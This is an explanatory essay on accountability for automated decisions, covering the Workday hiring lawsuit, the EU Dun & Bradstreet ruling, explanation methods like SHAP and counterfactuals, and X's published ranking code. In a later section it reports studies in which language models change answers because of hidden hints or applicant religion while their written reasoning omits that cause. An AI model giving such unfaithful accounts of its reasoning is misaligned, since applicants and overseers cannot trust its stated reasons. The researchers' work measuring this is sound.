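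The reply is stronger against the complaint about reasons. If people are entitled to a true account of what caused a decision, human managers often fail to provide one, and it would be odd to demand more of a machine. But a stated reason also commits the employer to acting on it. An employer that rejects an applicant for lacking a degree has to reconsider if the applicant produces one, and has to apply the same rule to the next applicant. Scale matters too, because someone rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another company, but that helps less if both companies use the same model. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), consider this exclusion across companies the main problem with arbitrary decisions by software.

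Adding a person to the process doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In the health-care study, doctors made the final enrollment decisions, and 19.2 percent of the patients enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9 percent.

### Mobley v. Workday

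A major American lawsuit about hiring software involves both complaints. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruiting software to employers. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. His resume lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race.

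Much of the case has been about who can be held responsible. The court ruled that Workday is not an employment agency but could be an "agent" of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the rejecting and advancing of candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the plaintiffs proceed on disparate impact, the theory that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others.

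On May 16, 2025, the court conditionally certified a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for this step is low. In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, as HR Dive reported, but the age claim is still in the case. Claims under California law also remain. A judge allowed them in June 2026 because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

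In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

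The parties dispute the facts that Kleinberg and colleagues would want on record. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases, and Workday denies it. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data they obtained contain no ages. As for reasons, most applicants don't even know whether a model assessed them. Of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled one of the features. Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the other employers. If that is correct, it weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections, but it also means that applicants cannot tell whether the employer that rejected them had enabled one of the features.

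Some legislators have begun to settle by statute who is responsible. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### When the screener is a general language model

An employer can also ask a general language model to rank resumes instead of using specialized software. This removes most of the places where Kleinberg and colleagues would look for discrimination. The model was trained mainly to predict the next token, so there is no hiring outcome to criticize. Its inputs are whatever the resume contains, including names, hobbies and turns of phrase. The training data belong to another company, which usually keeps them secret. That company may have included some resume tasks in later stages of training, but the employer is unlikely to know whether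 it did.

The employer still chooses the prompt, the documents and the cutoff, so it is fair to ask the employer about them. A prompt like "Rank these people by fit with our culture" is hardly more precise than "find good workers". But if the ranking is biased, the employer can say that it did not train the model, and the developer can say that it did not build a hiring tool. The employer also can't retrain the model with a better label, which was the remedy in the health-care case. It can only rewrite the prompt, fine-tune the model if the developer allows it, or switch to another model.

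In 2025, David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two resumes, one under a woman's name and one under a man's, and asked them to pick the better candidate. He covered 70 professions and presented each pair twice, swapping the names the second time so that differences in qualifications would cancel out. Over about 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time. They also picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5 percent of the time, though no employer would give that order as a reason for a hiring decision.

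Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found that instructing language models to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black over White candidates and female over male candidates. The plaintiffs suing Workday allege the opposite bias, but the experiment did not test Workday's tools. The models could infer race from a candidate's college alone, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

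Karvonen and Marks nonetheless reduced the bias by finding the directions in the models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralizing them. This brought the differences below 2.5 percent in every case. They needed access to the models' internals, but they did not need to know how training had produced the bias. A finished model can therefore be at least partly repaired even if it is unsettled who is responsible for its training. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so an employer would have to repeat them on its current model.

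### New York City's bias audits

Tests of outputs remain possible even when the training is secret, and New York City has made them compulsory. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects members of each group:

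$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Mills puts the fines at up to $1,500 per violation per day.

This is a limited form of model governance. The law sets no ratio that a tool must reach and doesn't require the auditor to examine how it was trained. The ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so an audit would miss the discrimination that the 15,000 people in the Workday collective allege. A rejected applicant also can't learn from a group's ratio why they were rejected.

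Compliance appears to have been poor. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The number of actual violations is unknown, partly because the law covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that considers itself exempt publishes nothing, so outsiders can't tell it from one that is breaking the law.

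## A refused phone contract: explaining a model's decision to the person affected

Unlike New York's audit law, European Union law entitles a rejected applicant to a reason, at least when software alone makes a decision with serious consequences. The leading judgment on what that reason has to contain is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which concerns a refused phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

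### The dispute

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment had found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that rates people's creditworthiness, had provided the assessment. CK wanted to know how D&B had arrived at this result.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for entering into a contract. Even then, the person may demand that a human step in and may contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

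The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to supply this information. D&B had given CK only a score and the statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to say more, and lost in 2019. D&B added nothing after the ruling, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that D&B had done enough. CK then went to court to challenge the city's decision.

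The Vienna court that heard her case appointed an expert, who listed what D&B would have to disclose: the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check what D&B disclosed. She had good reason to check, because the information D&B had sent her showed very good credit, while the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of the information the expert had listed CK could demand.

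### What D&B had to explain

In December 2023, the Court of Justice had already held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. D&B therefore could not excuse itself just by saying that the phone operator made the decision.

In CK's case the Court ruled that Article 15(1)(h) contains a genuine right to an explanation. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if the calculation is complicated.

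The Court held that D&B would not satisfy this duty by handing over the formula or a detailed description of every step, because CK needs an explanation she can use to contest the decision. Few people could do that with a page of algebra. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score D&B sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, D&B would also have to explain why.

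D&B cannot decide alone what to withhold from CK as a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, or would expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion.

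The ruling opens the model black box by addressing both of its sources. The duty to submit the information to a judge addresses secrecy, and the rule that a formula is not enough addresses incomprehensibility. The ruling does much less about the algorithm black box. The Vienna court had asked, among other questions, whether CK should learn where the parameters or input variables came from. The Court answered only about how the company used her own data to obtain a result. It didn't mention whether D&B had learned its formula from past customers or somebody had chosen the weights by hand, and CK could get everything the Court promised her without finding out.

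### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Under the current text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organization that uses the system, must provide these. The right covers most of the uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm COBALT.

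The new right is wider than the GDPR's in that it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. It is narrower in other ways. The decision must come from a listed use, the person must believe it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 will have limited practical effect for such reasons and will remain secondary to the GDPR. That seems right for someone in CK's position. She might also have trouble finding out who owes her the explanation, since one company ran the scoring and another refused the contract.

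The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, and nothing in that text postpones Article 86. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which will not apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027. While the postponement was still a draft, the European Commission explained in slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) that the article may already apply but has no practical effect, because no one is yet subject to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay partly to slow work on technical standards.

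Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems put on the market before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private lender that keeps an old scoring system unchanged may never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it can still owe one under the GDPR.

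### Three ways to explain a score

Neither law prescribes a technique. Data scientists mostly use three, and a small example is enough to compare them.

Suppose a lender's model gives 40 points to an applicant who has neither a stable job nor a long history at one address. A stable job alone raises the score to 60, a long address history alone raises it to 50, and both together raise it to 90. The lender approves anyone with at least 55. If an applicant has both, how many of her 90 points come from her job?

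The two facts have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. One way to divide the effect comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to share a team's winnings among its members. His method adds the members one at a time, records how much each one raises the total, and averages those amounts over every possible order. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee used these Shapley values as the basis for SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods.

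| | Job added first | History added first | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable job | 40 to 60: +20 | 50 to 90: +40 | 30 |
| Long address history | 60 to 90: +30 | 40 to 50: +10 | 20 |

The job gets 30 points and the history gets 20, which add up to the rise of 50. For $n$ factors the credit of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\,\big]$$

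where $B$ is the set of factors that come before $i$ in a given order and $v$ is the model's score when it has only those factors. Shapley proved that no other division meets a short list of reasonable conditions: the credits add up to the total, factors that contribute equally get equal credit, a factor that never changes anything gets none, and the credits for two combined games are the sums of the credits for each. The calculation grows quickly. Twenty factors already have 1,048,576 combinations, so SHAP usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

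Local linear approximation takes a different route. The best-known version is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, asks the model to score each one, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. In essence, it looks for the linear formula $g$ that minimizes

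$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

where $z$ runs over the altered copies, $f(z)$ is the model's score and $\pi(z)$ is the closeness of a copy to the real file. LIME also limits how many factors $g$ may contain, so that a person can read it.

The lending example has only four possible files. If the real file gets full weight, a file with one change gets half and the file with two changes gets a quarter, then the job is worth about 33 points in the fitted formula and the address history about 23. If the file with two changes gets no weight, the figures become 40 and 30.

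Counterfactual explanations dispense with credits and describe a change that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. The program searches for the smallest change to a file $x$ that reaches the cutoff $c$:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge c$$

Here $d$ measures how different the altered file $x'$ is from the real one. For an applicant with neither advantage, a stable job would have been enough because it gives 60 points, while a long address history gives only 50 and would not. This explanation is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK.

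### Where the methods disagree

The three sets of figures for the same applicant and the same model (30 and 20, 33 and 23, 40 and 30) are all calculated correctly, but they measure slightly different things. Without her job, this applicant would lose 40 points, while 30 is her job's fair share of the total. Every method ranks the job first here, but in realistic cases they can disagree even about the order. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six common methods in 2022 and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most and whether those factors helped or hurt. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, most of whom had met such conflicts in their work and had no principled way to resolve them. Some trusted the method they liked best.

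A company that can choose its method can therefore also choose, within limits, what its explanation will contain. It can also change the explanation by choosing a different comparison point. An applicant with neither advantage scores 40, the same as the starting score, so when she is compared with that score, both her Shapley credits are zero and do not explain the refusal. Compared with a successful applicant who scores 90, she is 30 points short because of her job and 20 short because of her address.

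In 2024, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proved a more basic limit on methods, including SHAP, whose credits add up to the total and combine linearly. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks of moderate size, these credits can be no better than random guessing at showing how a small change in the input would affect the output.

A case with one factor shows why. Suppose an income of €20,000 gives 40 points and the applicant's income of €30,000 gives 60. Income gets a credit of 20, whatever scores the model gives at other incomes. At €32,000 the score might be 65, or 55 if the model has picked up some oddity in the data. The credit is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether earning a little more would help her. But the lender can find out at once by entering €32,000. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that, once someone has specified the question,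 running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than a general-purpose method.

This favors counterfactuals, which state what the model actually does with a certain input, but they have weaknesses too. Each refusal by a large model usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the company picks which one to send. Some describe changes that no one can make, such as being younger, or that take years, such as staying at the same address. The company may also retrain the model before an applicant finishes making the suggested change. Like the truthful answer about expected costs in the health-care case, a counterfactual describes the rule without justifying it.

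A more faithful explanation is not necessarily more useful. A complete formula is as faithful as an explanation can be, but the Court of Justice rejected it as insufficient. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at deciding when to follow it. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to look at. These participants were users of a model, not people affected by its decisions, but the result is a reason not to assume that disclosure helps by itself.

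All of this depends on the company being honest. Researchers have shown that a company can manipulate such explanations to make a discriminatory model appear fair.

### What survives for language models

A lender may now give the whole application to a large language model and ask for a decision. LIME and SHAP fit this case poorly. The natural factors are words, and removing words produces sentences nobody would write, or reverses a sentence's meaning if the missing word is "not". CK could also hardly use a list of credits for 500 separate words as an explanation.

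Changing the input and running the model again still works. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this procedure for loans, hiring and university admissions. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, the procedure generates two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers then count how often the tested model approves only the first version and how often it approves only the second. If one of these results is significantly more common than the other, the factor influences the decisions.

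In the loan example, Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, assessed pairs of applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 more approvals. In one pair, its stated reason for rejecting the first version was that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income. Its stated reason for approving the second was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Religion was given as a reason in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

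The researchers tested seven models and found other influences that rarely appeared in the models' stated reasons, among them gender, race, fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing. Most of the effects in the hiring task were between 3 and 5 points. A third of all the effects they detected have confidence intervals that include zero, so some may not be real. Many other factors that affected the decisions did appear in the stated reasons, and the researchers excluded those cases. The main limitation for explaining an individual decision is that the researchers collected only one response to each version. A single reversal could be chance, so a lender would have to run both versions many times to explain one refusal.

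The religion example shows the problem with a language model's most convenient explanation, the one it writes itself. Reasoning models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is usually concise and intelligible, as the Court of Justice requires, but it may not describe the procedure "actually applied".

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question normally, then answered it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, presumably because of the hint, Young checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. There were 10,276 such switches, and another language model, acting as judge, found an acknowledgment in 69.7 percent of them. The rate depended heavily on the hint.

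| What the hint consisted of | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

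Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. These rates are higher than those in a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which used the same six types of hint and found 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same responses differently also raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. No single number therefore measures how honest written reasoning is, but according to the main judge, every model left out the hint in a substantial share of cases.

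Another finding matters more for someone like CK. Young searched for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to select one answer and didn't ask them to explain it. Either way, a customer who receives only the final answer gets the less informative text.

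*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of testing. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an incomplete account is not necessarily false and the written steps may still have led to the answer. Its evidence is experiments on three small models, which also used a professor's supposed opinion as the hint. The objection is fair if the purpose is to find out whether written reasoning contains useful information about a model, but a legal explanation has a stricter purpose. If religion tipped the decision and the letter discusses only debts, every sentence in the letter may be true, and the applicant will still contest the wrong thing. CK was in much the same position when D&B's information described her credit as very good.

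Methods for reading a model's internal activity may eventually be used to check what it writes. For now, a lender that uses a language model has better grounds for reporting the results of repeated tests with altered applications than for passing on the model's own explanation of its decision.

### Rudin's case for models that need no explanation

In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organizations should use interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes.

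Her central argument is against explaining a model by imitating it with a simpler one. An imitation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary, but one that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell which group their case is in. She also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized facts. Many models tend to fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is simple.

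Her best-known example is COMPAS, a secret commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. On data from Broward County in Florida, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked teams to build black boxes for home-loan data and explain them. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported that it performed about as well as the black boxes.

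One reply is that the dilemma about imitation applies to LIME, which replaces the model with an approximation, but not to every explanation. "You would have been approved with a stable job" is either true or false, and the lender can check it by running the model with that change.

Inaccurate decisions can also harm people. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. London thinks they should judge diagnostic software by similar evidence, and that insisting on interpretability could deprive patients of a better diagnosis. His argument is less convincing for credit. A patient and a doctor both want the correct diagnosis, but a lender can profit from a model that is accurate on average while treating some people unfairly, and those people need grounds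 to object.

Interpretable models also have limits that Rudin's examples don't test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants could see the whole model and still overlooked large errors. Søgaard's Naive Bayes classifier uses only elementary arithmetic, but it has a million parameters, too many for anyone to survey. A short formula for predicting medical costs would have been easy to read but would have made the same mistake as the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Rudin's remedy makes such a mistake easier to spot, but it doesn't reveal who chose to predict costs, or why.

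The most serious limit is that Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of facts, and nobody has a short list of rules that can process a 10-page business plan as well as a language model can. This limit doesn't apply to a decision like the one about CK, which apparently rested on things like her age and address, and a company that uses a black box for such a decision should have to show that it gains something by it. Where applications contain long texts, a lender could use a language model to extract specific facts, such as how long the applicant has held a job, and a short public formula to make the decision. The extraction would remain opaque, but the applicant could check each extracted fact against her own documents and correct any errors.

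## X's published code and open-weight language models: two partial disclosures

CK had to go to court to learn how a company had scored her. Some companies publish parts of their AI systems voluntarily, though rarely the whole system. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that ranks posts but not the trained model at its center, so outsiders can read how X uses the model but can't run it themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its language models but not the data they were trained on. Outsiders can run these models without knowing how training produced them.

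### How a post reaches a feed on X

X's default feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes the version that X published in August 2026. A system called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, while other systems search the rest of X for suitable posts. A model called Phoenix then estimates how likely the person is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it, copying its link, blocking its author or reporting it. Phoenix is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots.

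X combines these estimates into one score:

$$S = \sum_a c_a \, p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $c_a$ is a coefficient that X's staff choose. X calls these coefficients "weights", but they are different from a model's internal weights, which are learned during training. In August the coefficient was 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report.

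Suppose Phoenix gives a post a 10 percent chance of a like, 1 percent of a reply, 0.1 percent of a copied link and 0.005 percent of a report. Counting only these four actions, the score is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.0117, or about 0.108. If the predicted chance of a report rises to 0.05 percent, or 1 in 2,000, the score falls to 0.003 and the post has little chance of appearing.

The coefficients in X's code multiply predictions about one viewer, not counts of what other people have done, and a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report. Some readers of the code divided the size of the report coefficient, 234, by the like coefficient, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a correction the next day.

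X then adjusts the scores. A post from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps 75 percent of its score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the code, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent and the third about 44 percent. Separate filters remove posts labeled as spam or as violating X's rules, and they are stricter when the viewer doesn't follow the author.

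All of this is readable. But in the example, the change from 0.108 to 0.003 came entirely from a prediction, and the code doesn't show why Phoenix would predict that this viewer will report this post.

### Two repositories

X has spread its releases over two public collections of code, which people often confuse.

| Date | Repository | What X added | What X held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 2023 | twitter/the-algorithm | Code for finding, ranking and filtering posts | Ranking model, user data |
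| September 2025 | twitter/the-algorithm | A rebuilt feed, with labels produced by the language model Grok | Ranking models, Grok's instructions, coefficients in use |
| January 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A rewritten system built around Phoenix | Trained model, training data, coefficients |
| May 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | A program that runs from start to finish, with a small demonstration model | Production model |
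| August 2026 | xai-org/x-algorithm | Coefficients, filters, training code, synthetic data | Real training data and, apparently, the trained production model |

According to PPC Land (2026), the January code included no trained model, so it could not be run as released. It also lacked the advertising code that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promised ten days earlier. The May update partly addressed the missing model. xAI's *x algorithm* (2026) describes a "mini Phoenix model" with two transformer layers, packaged in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. In Bessi's (2026) view, this update turned an "open source dump" into a system people could run.

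The small demonstration model is useful for learning how the parts fit together, but it is weak evidence of how X's production model behaves. The production model is larger, and X keeps training it on new user behavior, while the demonstration model is a frozen copy. If a researcher found that the demonstration model favored angry posts, X could reply that the production model doesn't, and nobody outside the company could check.

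The August release was much larger. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, said that outsiders could run some of the systems, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov mentions synthetic data and scaled-down configurations for experiments, which suggests that X kept the real data and the full trained model private.

Even published numbers cause confusion when X changes them. A widely repeated figure from 2023 values a reply at 27 times another action, but sources disagree about which action. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, says a reply was worth 27 retweets. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), University of St. Gallen researchers who audited the older repository, say 27 likes. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's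 Leadership* lists revised coefficients of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes but only 13.5 retweets. The most likely explanation is that the original README, the file that documents the code, gave a reply 27 points and Twitter later halved it. Both claims would then have been correct when the weights they describe were in use, a few days or weeks apart.

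### How decisions moved from the code into the model

One common account is that X once ranked posts by a formula anyone could read and now uses a neural network instead. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, gave roughly this account in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He said the old system counted likes, shares and replies, whereas the new one relies on Grok's estimate of how likely a person is to like or share a post.

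This is wrong about 2023. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published that year by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explained that Twitter's models were already trained on users' past engagement to rank posts. The new transformer also did not replace the hand-set coefficients, which X hid in January 2026 and published in August.

X removed most of the hand-written rules around the model. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could read this rule and object to it. By September 2025 the multipliers were gone, and the checkmark had become one of many inputs to the ranking model. It may still help or hurt an author, but readers can't tell which from the code. X wrote in its documentation for the January 2026 system that it had removed "every single hand-engineered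 feature and most heuristics". Phoenix relies mainly on what each person has liked, replied to and shared.

Gregor Wiedemann, a media researcher in Hamburg, argues in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his worldview into the code. He reasons that a model trained on engagement learns that anger keeps people on the platform, and that populist and right-wing accounts are good at provoking it. The mechanism is plausible, but Wiedemann didn't measure it in this model. The large negative coefficients for blocks and reports also count against posts likely to anger viewers into blocking or reporting them. Only tests of the feeds themselves could show how these effects balance out.

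His argument does identify a change in who can answer for the result. Someone at Twitter typed the number 4, and people could have asked the company why. If training produces the same advantage for paying authors, no line of code contains it and perhaps nobody intended it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such decisions are becoming invisible even to X's own engineers. Publishing more code would not make them visible again, because secrecy is then no longer the only obstacle.

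### Reading 615,000 lines backward

Bekavac and Mayer's audit is the most thorough attempt to find out how much such a release reveals. It covers twitter/the-algorithm after the September 2025 update, not the newer repository. Very few audits inspect source code. A 2025 review of 176 audits of online platforms found only one that did, and it was about news apps.

The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backward from the finished feed. For each decision that affects what a user sees, they looked for the code responsible and then traced its inputs until they could fully explain the decision or reached something X had not published. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references between files and checked every claim about the code themselves.

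They sorted what they found into four levels.

| Level | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers X uses | The reduction for posts by accounts the viewer doesn't follow: 0.75 in the code, but X can override it |
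| III. Interface only | That the code asks another system for an answer | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into feeds |

They then followed a single post through the code, a reply by an author with a blue checkmark, shown to someone who doesn't follow that author. The rule that the reply must be less than 48 hours old is fully visible. The steps that matter more are harder to inspect. The ranking model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but it runs on a separate service that X didn't release, and the code adds up the predictions using coefficients that are all set to zero in the public version. Finally, the code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 percent of the score, unless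 X uses other numbers in practice.

In thirteen cases, tracing code that runs led to something missing from the release. These cases fall into four groups, each of which leaves different questions unanswered.

| What is missing | Dead ends | What an auditor can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranking models, the coefficients in use, and details of the similarity and reputation scores | 5 | How X scores posts, how much a paid checkmark counts, which behavior X rewards |
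| The system that produces Grok's labels, their definitions, and the codes for its topics | 3 | What makes a post "spam" or "low quality", and how many legitimate posts X removes by mistake |
| The evergreen table, an index of evergreen videos, the source of the other verification badges, and a video product | 4 | Who selects content for extra distribution, and by what criteria |
| On/off switches for Grok's labels and other components | 1 | Which parts of the code run at all |

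Readers can still answer some questions from the code. For example, Grok labels posts as politically left, right or neutral, and a comment in the code says this label is only for statistics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found that no filter, model input or ranking rule in the release uses it. But they also found code that can record how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each identified user has been shown. This recording is off by default, and readers can't tell from the release whether X has turned it on or what other systems do with the counts.

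The audit also shows how easily published code can mislead. X had left parts of the 2023 system in the repository, including references to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. No working part of the 2025 feed uses them. An auditor who didn't check whether they were still in use could have accused X of suppressing competitors on the basis of abandoned code. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 such references to missing settings, nearly three times the number of genuine dead ends.

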